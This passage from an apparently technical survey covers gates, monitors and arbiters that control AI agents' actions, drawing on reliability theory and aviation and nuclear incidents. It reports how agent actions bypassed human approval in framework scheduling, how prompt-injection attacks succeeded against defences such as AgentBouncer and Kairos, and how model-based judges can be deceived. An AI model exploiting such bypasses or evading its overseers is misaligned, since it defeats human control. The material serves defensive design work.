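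Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when the problem occurs. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came later on the same branch as the approval.

Khan tested whether real models would trigger the fault by connecting four of them to LangGraph and giving them three tasks chosen as likely to trigger it. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Every time a model proposed the dangerous combination, the framework carried it out. The same happened when GPT-4o ran on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js.

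The 18% overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, the models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, the combination that the main experiment measured. Of GPT-4o's 52 such batches, 9 contained two or more consequential actions. On five tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that took effect while a person was deciding. The models are no longer current, but the weakness is in how the frameworks schedule work, so a new model would avoid it only if it tended not to put such actions in the same batch.

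There are three ways to handle an approval request when branches run in parallel. The framework can make every branch with consequential actions wait, it can let actions escape, or something can hold each action at the point where it would take effect. Khan chose the third and built SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before acting. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
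2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The other branches can keep reading and computing while an action waits. No action bypassed the gate in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks. A framework could include its own gate, but a single external gate can serve several frameworks and keeps working when they are updated.

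The formal checking covered the gate's small decision core. Khan proved its safety properties for any number of runs and actions in a mathematical model. A program also searched all of the roughly 75 million states of a limited version in which requests arrive in any order. To check the real code against the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference, which is strong evidence but not proof that they match. The work also exposed two faults in earlier versions of the gate. One of these faults could have let the gate release the same action twice.

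In a trial on the customer-service benchmark, the gate added about a millisecond to each write, in conversations that lasted over half a minute, and it released all 20 legitimate writes. Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code. Finding every tool that needs those lines takes more work, because the repair depends on complete mediation. Khan says that one unwrapped tool bypasses the gate unless the operating system blocks it.

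### Where to put the arbiter

An arbiter is weakest when it is written into the agent's prompt, which contains the model's instructions. Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model can ignore the rules, other text can override them, and nobody can verify that a model will follow them.

A check inside the agent's framework is real code and can inspect the exact tool and inputs the agent has chosen. But developers may have to modify the framework and recheck it after each update, and the check can't inspect the actions inside a script that the agent writes and runs. If the framework's scheduling is faulty, as in Khan's tests, a check that depends on it is faulty too.

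Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, runs outside the agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every change to the user's files and every network request has to cross the machine's boundary, whether a tool or a script caused it. Kairos can release an action, refuse it or defer it. While a file change is deferred, the agent continues on a private copy, and Kairos decides once there is more evidence of what the change does. Kairos has to decide at once on any request whose answer the agent needs.

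Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents contain an attacker's instructions. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Where it acts | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data | prompt | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | prompt | 44.6% | 87.6% |
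| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | framework | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, which fixes a program before reading outside text | framework | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | system boundary | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The table gives only limited evidence about placement, because AgentDojo simulates its tools and so had no real boundary to guard. Hempel and colleagues fed the simulated calls to Kairos through an adapter, so the results test how Kairos decides. The case for its position rests on the design argument that scripts cross the boundary too, and on separate measurements of overhead, which was about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request. Deferral also lowers task completion. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos, against a published 55.5% without it.

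An arbiter at the boundary also has less information about what an action means. It receives a write to a file or a request to an address, where a check in the framework would receive "refund this customer". *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), designed for coding agents, works at the level of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. To restore the context, it gives the arbiter the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation. It also routes network traffic through a proxy that can read the full request, because the system call reveals only an address.

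He and Yu's broker guards the target instead. It receives each operation in the target's own terms, and the agent can't bypass it as long as the target accepts changes only from the broker. However, it protects nothing else. The database gate belongs at the target because the owners want to protect the database, which can reject every credential except the gate's. If they also worried about the agent leaking data by email, they would need a boundary around the agent too.

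### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A fixed-rule arbiter can meet Anderson's third requirement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which uses a logic language in which every check finishes and has exactly one answer. One of its rules blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends, through any number of steps, on both an untrusted document and a secret file. The guarantee holds only if FORGE sees each action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about where information came from.

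Agenra goes further, with machine-checked proofs for its core. But the proofs don't show whether the rules match what the owner wants. In the example of the report for Alice, the first version of the policy left out a rule about where the text must come from, so the agent could have sent her any public text.

Changing a rule can also introduce errors. Even a change that only adds permission can block legitimate work and allow a forbidden action. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete A and B once each. The first permission on the list covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first to cover either object. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Of 51 policy changes that the team wrote as tests, Agenra's checks certified all 21 that kept the existing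 workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

The case for using a language model as arbiter is that nobody can write rules for every task in advance. AgentBouncer sends each unfamiliar system call to a model, which checks whether the call is safe and necessary for the task. Joos and Pradel tested it on 340 attacks hidden in ordinary programming tasks. Attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time without a defence and 10.6% with AgentBouncer, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without it. The model decided only about 8 of the 28,000 system calls in a typical task, because fixed rules and saved decisions handled the rest. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

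When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything that the rules didn't allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its ordinary tasks, down from 73%. In a similar test by Hempel and colleagues, Kairos completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks without deferral or the model that judged deferred actions, down from 85.1%, and was not measurably safer.

The model made AgentBouncer somewhat less secure, but the test detected no such loss for Kairos, probably because the attacks differed. Most AgentDojo attacks introduce an address or recipient that Kairos can trace to an untrusted source, while many of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved steps that look harmless alone, such as reading a file. When an attacker adapted to Kairos over several rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mainly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

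The main weakness of a model as arbiter is that it reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Attacks on AgentBouncer succeeded twice as often when the attacker could write part of the task description, although most of those attacks were not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues tested the model-based permission checks in two coding agents. Both checks blocked the action whenever the model failed to give a usable answer, but they also read text from the agent they were judging. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies here too, since such decisions accounted for 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer.

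It matters a great deal whether the model can release actions or only block them. In the database example, where both monitors must approve, one harmful proposal in 100 gets through if they fail independently. Suppose the owners tire of false alarms and let the judge decide whatever the rule check blocks, while everything the rule check approves goes straight through. The chance that a harmful proposal gets through becomes

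$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

which is 19 times as high. Kairos limits this danger by giving its rules a separate power to forbid, which the model can't overrule. The model decides only cases in which the rules neither vouch for an action nor forbid it. The database gate should keep its own decision logic fixed in the same way, and treat the language model as a monitor whose approval is necessary but never enough.

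### Making the worker supply the evidence

Certified Control, the design by Jackson and colleagues, lets a simple arbiter make difficult judgements, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The complex driving software must produce a certificate containing its proposed action and evidence that the action is safe. A small checker examines the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

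To drive straight on, for example, the driving software submits a selection of points from the laser scanner. Each point shows that the beam travelled from the car to that point without hitting anything. If the points cover the path ahead densely enough, no obstacle above a certain size can fit between them. The scanner signs its readings, so the driving software can't forge them.

This solves the problem of a simple monitor having to either miss the motorcycle or brake for the snow. The driving software can use any method, including a neural network, to leave out reflections from snowflakes. The checker needs only enough long-distance readings across the path, so it doesn't have to recognize snow. A motorcycle in the path blocks those readings. If the software wrongly discards it as snow, the evidence has a gap and the certificate fails. The trusted base still includes the scanner and the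 brakes, but it no longer includes the software that interprets the scene.

The database gate could require evidence in the same way. Before a large deletion, the agent would supply a receipt signed by the backup service for a recent, restorable copy, along with the database's own count of the rows affected. The gate can check both without understanding the agent's reason for the deletion. Wu and colleagues, whose grants also depend on evidence, caution that such a check can't establish that the evidence is true. The owners therefore have to trust the backup service as well.

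The method works only for dangers that the designers can turn into a checkable condition, such as whether the path is clear or whether a recent backup exists. They can't write such a condition for whether a customer meant to close an account, so for questions like that the database still needs its language-model judge, and sometimes a person.

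## Staying safe and in service when the arbiter or a monitor fails

A fault in the arbiter affects every change, because every change has to pass through it. The arbiter can stop responding, as Google's Service Control did in June 2025. It can also respond late, return a wrong decision or, if it runs on several machines, return two different decisions on the same request. The monitors that supply its input can fail in the same ways.

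### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | In the example database | How to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The gate crashes | A watchdog timer runs out | Block changes and start a spare gate |
| Slow | The language-model judge takes ten minutes | A time limit passes | Count the missing answer as a refusal |
| Wrongly permissive | The gate releases a proposal that a monitor blocked | The auditor compares releases with the monitors' verdicts | Cancel the gate's credential, then undo the change |
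| Wrongly restrictive | The gate refuses harmless proposals | Refusals rise, or a harmless test change fails | Offer a reduced service and let a person decide urgent cases |
| Inconsistent | Two copies of the gate disagree | Compare their answers | Block the change until enough copies agree |

A silent gate is the easiest failure to handle, because it fails closed without anybody having to act. But somebody or something has to notice the silence before service can be restored. A watchdog can do this. It is a timer that a program must keep resetting, and if the program misses a reset, the watchdog restarts it or hands over to a spare. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a software version, which uses a regular "heartbeat" message, in a driverless racing car that can reach about 175 miles per hour.

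A heartbeat shows only that the program is running. The gate could still send heartbeats while its database connection is dead or while it approves everything. It is safer to also send test proposals along the whole path. A harmless write to a test table should succeed, and a forbidden command aimed at an empty dummy table should fail.

The gate needs a time limit for slow monitors and a rule for what happens when a monitor exceeds it. A missing answer should not count as approval, because anyone who could overload a monitor could then bypass it. If the limit is too short, legitimate proposals fail when monitors are busy, but if it is too long, proposals queue up and approvals go out of date.

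Failing closed does not protect against a gate that is wrongly permissive, because the gate detects no fault that would make it close. Something outside the gate has to detect the fault and respond to it. The owners should cancel the credential at the database, since a faulty gate may not execute a stop command.

When a component fails, a system can often run in a reduced mode instead of shutting down completely. Depending on the fault, the car described by Harder and colleagues switches to a more reliable source of data, prevents an improper manoeuvre or comes to a stop. They criticise earlier racing-car safety checks that could only stop the car. If the database's judge fails, a person can decide on urgent proposals while the rest wait. Letting the rule check decide alone would raise the share of harmful proposals that get through from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, even if the monitors normally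 fail independently. The owners might still accept that for small, easily reversed changes, such as adding an order.

A recovery procedure for the gate could run as follows:

1. Keep the database read-only and save the gate's records before restarting anything.
2. Compare the database's log with those records, to find changes that the gate began but never recorded as finished.
3. Set aside the proposal that the gate was handling when it failed, because it may cause the same crash again.
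4. Cancel all earlier approvals and make the agent apply again.
5. Run the test proposals, including the one that should fail.
6. Reopen gradually, so that the backlog doesn't overload the gate.

A person should give the order to reopen, because the agent has an interest in getting its changes through and an automatic restart can repeat the same crash for hours.

### When blocking is the dangerous choice

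On 12 May 1997 the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300-600, let their speed fall too low as they levelled off near West Palm Beach, Florida, and the aircraft stalled. According to *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the upset began at 16,000 feet and the aircraft rolled to extreme angles left and right.

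A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the main flight displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified. In effect it failed closed, withholding data that looked unreliable but that the pilots needed.

NTSB (1997) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and their poor recovery technique. The blank displays did not cause the stall, but the investigators thought the reset serious enough to call for modified software in every aircraft of the type. In the meantime, the NTSB wanted pilots to know that the displays might go blank for several seconds, so that they would turn quickly to the standby instruments.

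Failing closed can also harm the database. If the gate crashes just after letting a harmful change through, the auditor may find the change in time but be unable to undo it. Restoring the old data is itself a write, which must pass through the gate. The auditor's 0.05 chance of failure holds only if the old data can be restored. A closed gate also delays protective changes, such as removing an account that an attacker has taken over. If the gate closes partway through a change with several steps, money can be deducted from one account but not yet added to another. Databases can prevent such partial changes by applying either all the steps or none.

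For the other two cases, the owners need an emergency credential that doesn't depend on the gate. They could lock it away so that two people have to approve its use, limit it to restoring snapshots and disabling accounts, and have the auditor examine every use. The credential is another way to write to the database, so the bypass probability has to include the chance that someone misuses it.

### One gate on several machines

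Running the gate on several machines can keep it in service when one breaks. The gate still acts as a single arbiter for the agent and the database, as long as the database accepts a change only when the required number of machines have approved it. That number determines which kind of failure becomes rarer.

Suppose each gate has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of releasing a proposal that it should block, and a probability $q = 0.001$ of blocking one that it should release. Silence counts as blocking. If the gates fail independently, the results are:

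| Arrangement | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | $p$ = 0.0001 | $q$ = 0.001 |
| Two gates, either can block | $p^2$ = 0.00000001 | $2q - q^2$ ≈ 0.002 |
| Two gates, both must block | $2p - p^2$ ≈ 0.0002 | $q^2$ = 0.000001 |
| Three gates, two decide | $3p^2 - 2p^3$ ≈ 0.00000003 | $3q^2 - 2q^3$ ≈ 0.000003 |

Adding a second gate reduces either the number of legitimate proposals wrongly blocked or the number of unsafe ones wrongly allowed, but increases the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, because the result is wrong only if two gates make the same mistake. If the agent makes 100,000 legitimate proposals a year and a single gate wrongly blocks 100 of them, two gates that can each block would wrongly block 200, and three gates that vote would wrongly block fewer than one.

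These figures do not hold if the gates run the same program and that program has a design fault, as the copies of Service Control did. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) describes a method by Bishop and Povyakalo that accounts for this by assuming that any input that makes one replica fail makes them all fail. If every wrongful release came from an error in the gate's code, the middle column would be 0.0001 in all four rows.

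Copies of the gate protect against power cuts, broken disks and crashed machines. These faults mostly cause wrongful blocks, so the reason to copy the gate is to keep the database in service. Preventing wrongful releases requires a gate that engineers have verified, or several gates with different designs. Even if the monitors fail independently, both approve a harmful proposal 100 times as often as the gate overrides them to release one, so the gate's wrongful releases are not the system's weakest point.

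Voting also needs a reliable way to count the votes, or the counter becomes a new single point of failure. One solution is to split the write credential cryptographically, so that any two of the three gates can sign a change together but none can sign alone. The database then checks one signature and doesn't need a separate counter.

A cheaper design has one active gate and one on standby. It typically fails when the link between them breaks and the standby gate takes over while the old one is still working, so both release changes. To prevent this, each takeover can raise a number that the active gate attaches to its changes, and the database can reject changes with an old number.

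### When the copies have to agree

The voting table assumes that all the gates judge the same proposal against the same records. This assumption is hard to meet when a decision depends on earlier ones. Say the rules allow one deletion a day, and two requests, X and Y, arrive almost together. Gate 1 receives X first and votes for X. Gate 2 receives Y first and votes for Y. Gate 3, which is faulty or controlled by an attacker, sends one side a vote for X and the other a vote for Y. Both deletions have two votes out of three, although gates 1 and 2 have followed the rules.

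A fourth gate and a threshold of three votes prevent this. Two conflicting decisions would need six votes, but there can be at most five, because the three working gates cast one each and the faulty gate can cast at most two.

The same counting works for any number of faults. Let there be $n$ gates, of which up to $f$ may behave arbitrarily. Those $f$ may never answer, so the system has to be able to act on $n - f$ votes. Two conflicting decisions need $2(n - f)$ votes. The working gates cast $n - f$ and the faulty ones up to $2f$, a total of $n + f$. Conflicting decisions are impossible if

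$$2(n - f) > n + f, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > 3f$$

so the designer needs at least $3f + 1$ replicas. The votes may still split with no side reaching the threshold, and agreement protocols therefore add further rounds of messages to settle on one order of requests. If faulty machines only ever fall silent, $2f + 1$ replicas are enough. Fewer than $3f + 1$ can also be enough if the gates sign their messages and the network guarantees delivery within a known time.

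The example database can avoid most of this work because all its changes end up in one place. It can keep the daily count and the list of used approvals itself, and reject the later of two conflicting changes. The gates then only have to check each proposal on its own, and three gates are enough because two can outvote a faulty one.

Some systems can't use voting. Harder and colleagues, for example, ruled it out for the sensors on a racing car because there were too few to reach a consensus and the competition's rules forbade adding more.

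### A backup simple enough to have no faults

Differently designed gates are less likely to share a fault, but it is hard to say how much less likely. For two fallible channels, Littlewood and Rushby give the probability that both fail on a demand as

$$p_A \times p_B + \text{covariance}$$

where the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 1% of the hard ones and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying would suggest that both fail on one in a million, but the true figure is $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or ten in a million. Assessors rarely know the covariance, and measuring it directly takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system.

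Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for systems like the one at Sizewell B, where a complex channel A has a much simpler partner B and either can make the plant safe. They call B perfect if it contains no fault that could ever make it fail. From here on, $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that B is imperfect. The argument goes like this:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
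2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. At worst, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its builders finished it, and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities multiply.

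The result is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Hard demands don't invalidate this calculation, because they affect when an imperfect B fails, and step 3 already covers the worst case for that. However, a claim about $p_B$ is stronger than a claim of a low failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby think that thorough analysis and formal proof could support values between 0.01 and 0.0001. If B failed even once in testing, the claim would no longer hold, and they would replace the whole channel.

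In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$, and an assessor's beliefs about them tend to move together. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would be bad news for B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both channels. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is

$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

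Half of the total comes from the shared causes, so better channels could at most halve it unless the assessor could also justify a smaller $C$. UK nuclear regulators recommend a limit of $10^{-5}$ on such claims.

### What later work changed

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) removed the need to judge how closely the assessor's beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ are linked. Its rule is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95% sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$ can be at least 90% sure that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-7}$.

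If the assessor needs a single overall probability of failure, the same beliefs guarantee only that it is no higher than about 0.05. The 5% doubt about A and the 5% doubt about B may concern the same circumstances, and nothing said so far rules out that A would then always fail and B would be imperfect. Firm upper limits help a great deal. If the assessor is certain that $p_A$ is below $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ below $10^{-1}$, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. (The paper prints $10^{-5}$ because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

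Another bound in the 2013 paper, $2 \times 10^{-6}$, is wrong. It is based on the same two 95% claims and the added belief that the average values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ lie below the claimed limits. But those beliefs allow a nine-in-a-million chance that A always fails and B is imperfect, which exceeds the bound by itself. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses a different formula that gives about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the same beliefs, 150 times the 2013 bound.

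Their main contribution concerns evidence from testing. A channel that fails once in a billion demands will pass any realistic number of tests, so a long run of successes can't distinguish it from a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some tiny number $\varepsilon$. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in its life, and an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-4}$ would give it a 99% chance of getting through them all. With $p_B$ now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

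$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A \times p_B$$

The extra term is small, and accepting it makes the test results useful as evidence. In one of their examples, the upper limit on the probability that B is imperfect stayed at 0.76 whether B had passed 100,000 tests or 10 million. Over the same range, the limit on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, fell from 0.74 to 0.00014. The benefit seems to appear only when the number of tests is well above $1/\varepsilon$, which is a lot of testing for most systems.

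Zhao and colleagues also warn against a shortcut they have seen in use, where the assessor multiplies pessimistic failure probabilities for two fallible channels, hoping that the pessimism makes up for the dependence between them. They know of no rigorous way to show that it does. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, try to give this reasoning a formal basis by asking how confident the assessor is that the channels do no worse than independent ones.

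Popov objects to step 3 of the original argument. If an imperfect B always fails when A does, a single demand on which A fails and B works proves that B is perfect. In Popov's example, an assessor starts with 50% doubt about B and observes 5,000 demands, with one failure of A. Under the model, the system is then certain never to fail. This is absurd, so assessors shouldn't use the worst-case assumption to learn from failures in service. The assumption still gives a sound bound for a forecast if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are assessed honestly.

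Applying the bound to the database's two current monitors would not help. The rule check misses one harmful proposal in ten, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes $p_B$ equal to 1, and the bound is just the judge's own 0.1. A narrower check is more promising, such as a few lines of code that refuse to delete a whole table unless a recent backup exists. If the judge misses one in ten deletions that lack a recent backup, and the owners have good grounds for being 99% sure that the small check has no fault, at most one in 1,000 gets through, plus any that get through because something defeats both checks.

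### What a monitor adds, and what its false alarms cost

An aircraft's fuel system works continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby switch to rates per hour for a worker with a monitor. Their formula for missed dangers is

$$\text{missed dangers per hour} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the worker fails dangerously, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a danger. $M_1$ is the rate of missed dangers caused by mechanisms the worker and monitor share, such as a common sensor.

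Take a worker that fails once in 10,000 hours, a monitor with one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, and a shared mechanism that fails once in a million hours:

$$10^{-6} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

The monitor makes undetected failures about 90 times rarer, a very large improvement given the fairly modest claim about its quality. But the shared mechanism now accounts for 91% of the remaining undetected failures. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the total by only 8%, whereas halving the shared mechanism's failure rate would reduce it by 45%. The engineers should therefore work next on separating the monitor from the worker.

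Aircraft certification guidelines similarly allow a system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a worker developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

An incident in February 2005 shows how a system can unintentionally come to depend on a shared mechanism. An Airbus A340-600 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its four engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. It landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between the tanks, with the healthier one acting as master. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had reset both computers after faults before departure, and that automatic transfer from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight.

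In *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the master computer's outputs had failed, which stopped the transfer of fuel, and that failures on the computers' data links kept the crew from getting timely warnings. The AAIB concluded that the master may have stayed in charge because the other computer's health rating was even lower.

A separate unit measured the fuel levels independently and could raise its own alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm as long as at least one of the fuel computers seemed to be working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule may have been meant to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels better. The rule also made the independent alarm depend on whether the equipment it was there to check seemed to be working.

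The investigators recommended that the independent alarm always reach the crew. The European aviation safety regulator's *Airworthiness Directive* (EASA, 2006) covered modifications to both the fuel control system and the warning computer. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks. An abnormal distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and they think monitoring it would be unlikely to cause false alarms. Similarly, a standby gate for the database should take over when the active gate's test changes stop reaching the database, even if the active gate reports that it is healthy.

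False alarms have a formula of their own:

$$\text{false alarms per hour} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

$P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, $F_{B2}$ is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them, and $M_2$ is the contribution of shared mechanisms. The worker's failure rate doesn't appear, so a more reliable worker doesn't reduce false alarms, which makes the requirement stricter. Where a false alarm has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a $P_{B2}$ of about $10^{-6}$, or about $10^{-3}$ if testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

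They multiply each rate by the severity of the failure and add the results to decide whether a monitor is worth having. In the worked case, the monitor prevents about $10^{-4}$ missed dangers per hour. If it raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, it lowers the total only if a false alarm is less than a tenth as severe as a missed danger. A warning light that sends the crew to a checklist easily meets this condition. Blanking the displays during a stall may not, because that can contribute to the loss of the aircraft.

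The formulas count only the monitor's own faults. The monitor on Flight 903 met its specification, so it could count as perfect in this calculation. The weakness was using a fast roll as a sign of faulty data, which works on almost every flight but fails in an upset. Littlewood and Rushby say that designers should treat such a sign as reliable to some degree, never as perfect, and should account for its errors in the safety case for the whole system. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for Flight 903, and that a fault-tolerant data link or checksums on the data would have been better. The database's rule check has the same limitation. Even a flawless program that blocks every deletion would refuse a customer's legitimate request to erase an account and allow an update that sets every price to zero.

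## Keeping monitors and auditors independent

Littlewood and Rushby's formula has a term for mechanisms shared by a worker and its monitor, and in the worked example that term made up 91% of the undetected failures. The formula can't identify those mechanisms, so engineers have to search for them. They should search before anyone assigns a probability, because a result like 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 looks complete and discourages further questions. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its reviews of digital control systems, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are. Engineers can still work out what the failures would do.

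### Finding what the layers share

The search can go like this:

1. List the worker, the monitors, the arbiter and the auditor. The database example has five parts, which makes ten pairs.
2. Write down everything each part needs in order to work, based on the running system and not on the design documents.
3. Compare the parts two at a time. Mark each item as shared, separate or unknown, and treat unknown items as shared.
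4. For each shared item, work out what both parts would do if it stopped, and what they would do if it kept running but gave wrong results.
5. Remove the sharing or limit its effect. Record whatever remains as a separate failure in the fault tree.
6. Repeat the comparison after every update or change of supplier.

The advice on running systems and unknown items follows *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which mentions a package of AI guardrails that silently failed to load most of its rules. An inventory based on the package's name and version would have listed protection that didn't exist.

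For the database, the comparison might produce a table like this:

| Shared item | How it can defeat both layers | How to remove or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sensors | Both monitors read the agent's summary, which omits a deletion | Have the gate send each monitor the exact command |
| Specification | The policy never mentions backups, so both monitors approve deleting them | Base one monitor's rules on a separate list of harms |
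| Design and training data | The agent and the judge learned the same mistaken idea of what a command does | Add a check that works differently, such as a trial run on a copy |
| Supplier and model family | Text that deceives the agent also deceives the judge | Use another supplier's model, and fixed rules for the worst harms |
| Hardware, power and network | One broken machine silences both monitors | Use separate machines, and count silence as refusal |
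| Maintenance and updates | One faulty script updates both monitors on the same evening | Update one at a time, with separate tools and accounts |
| People and budgets | A manager who is behind schedule loosens both monitors | Give another manager control of one monitor and its budget |

Sharing inputs or models between the two monitors is much more dangerous than sharing a power supply. If a shared power supply fails, neither monitor responds and the gate blocks everything, causing an outage. If both monitors receive the same wrong input, they keep responding and may both approve a harmful change. The owners should therefore separate the inputs and models first, and the power supplies later.

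A reactor's protection system has to act, so it is dangerous for it to go silent. The NRC also warns about failures that look like success. If only one part of the emergency cooling starts but the display shows that all of it has, the operators may take longer to respond than if nothing had started.

Separate teams can write completely different code and still copy the same omission from a shared specification, so this kind of dependence is hard to notice. Writing one monitor's rules in terms of outcomes helps. For example, a rule that the number of customer records may not fall by more than 1% in a day applies to every command that removes records, including commands nobody thought to forbid.

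Some sharing is unavoidable, because both monitors have to evaluate the same proposal and both depend on the gate to carry out their verdicts. Designers can at best keep the shared part small and check it thoroughly.

### Three searches from aviation

A list of components doesn't show which ones sit next to each other. Aircraft engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure in the three ways described in ARP4761A, the safety assessment guidelines that the standards body SAE International issued in December 2023.

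Particular risk analysis starts with an event outside the system, such as a bird strike or a bursting engine, and traces the damage through everything the event could reach. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that it could lose two and keep its flight controls, but the engine failure disabled all three.

A zonal analysis examines one compartment at a time for anything that could affect all the equipment in it, such as a loss of cooling air or a burst fluid line. A common mode analysis looks for a fault that could stop all the redundant components at about the same time, wherever they are. It always includes software, and it also covers manufacturing errors, since a bad batch of resistors could put the same weak part into every flight control computer.

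The common mode and zonal analyses find different problems. Two computers from different makers may pass the common mode analysis but fail the zonal one because they sit under the same pipe, while identical computers at opposite ends of the aircraft may fail the common mode analysis despite passing the zonal one.

Engineers start this work alongside the first hazard assessment of each system and repeat it as they implement the design in hardware and software. The early results become separation requirements, such as keeping two cables on opposite sides of the fuselage. Setting such a requirement at the start costs far less than moving a cable later.

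All three methods also apply to the database. For a particular risk, the owners could suppose that a thief takes an administrator's laptop, then trace everything the laptop can reach. A cloud account is a kind of zone, and if the gate, the auditor's records and the backups are all in one account, a single token like the one in the PocketOS case could delete them all. In a common mode analysis, the owners would check whether both monitors use the same model, code library or prompt.

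### The nuclear regulator's requirements

US regulations require designers of reactor protection systems to use diversity "to the extent practical". NRC explains how its staff judge whether a digital system has enough. The current version, Revision 9 of May 2024, isn't binding, but applicants have to explain where they depart from it. It applies a four-point policy that the Commission approved in 2023:

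1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk deserves.
2. The applicant must analyse each possible common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk assessment or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If a failure does add significant risk and no other measure is adequate, the plant needs a diverse means of protection.
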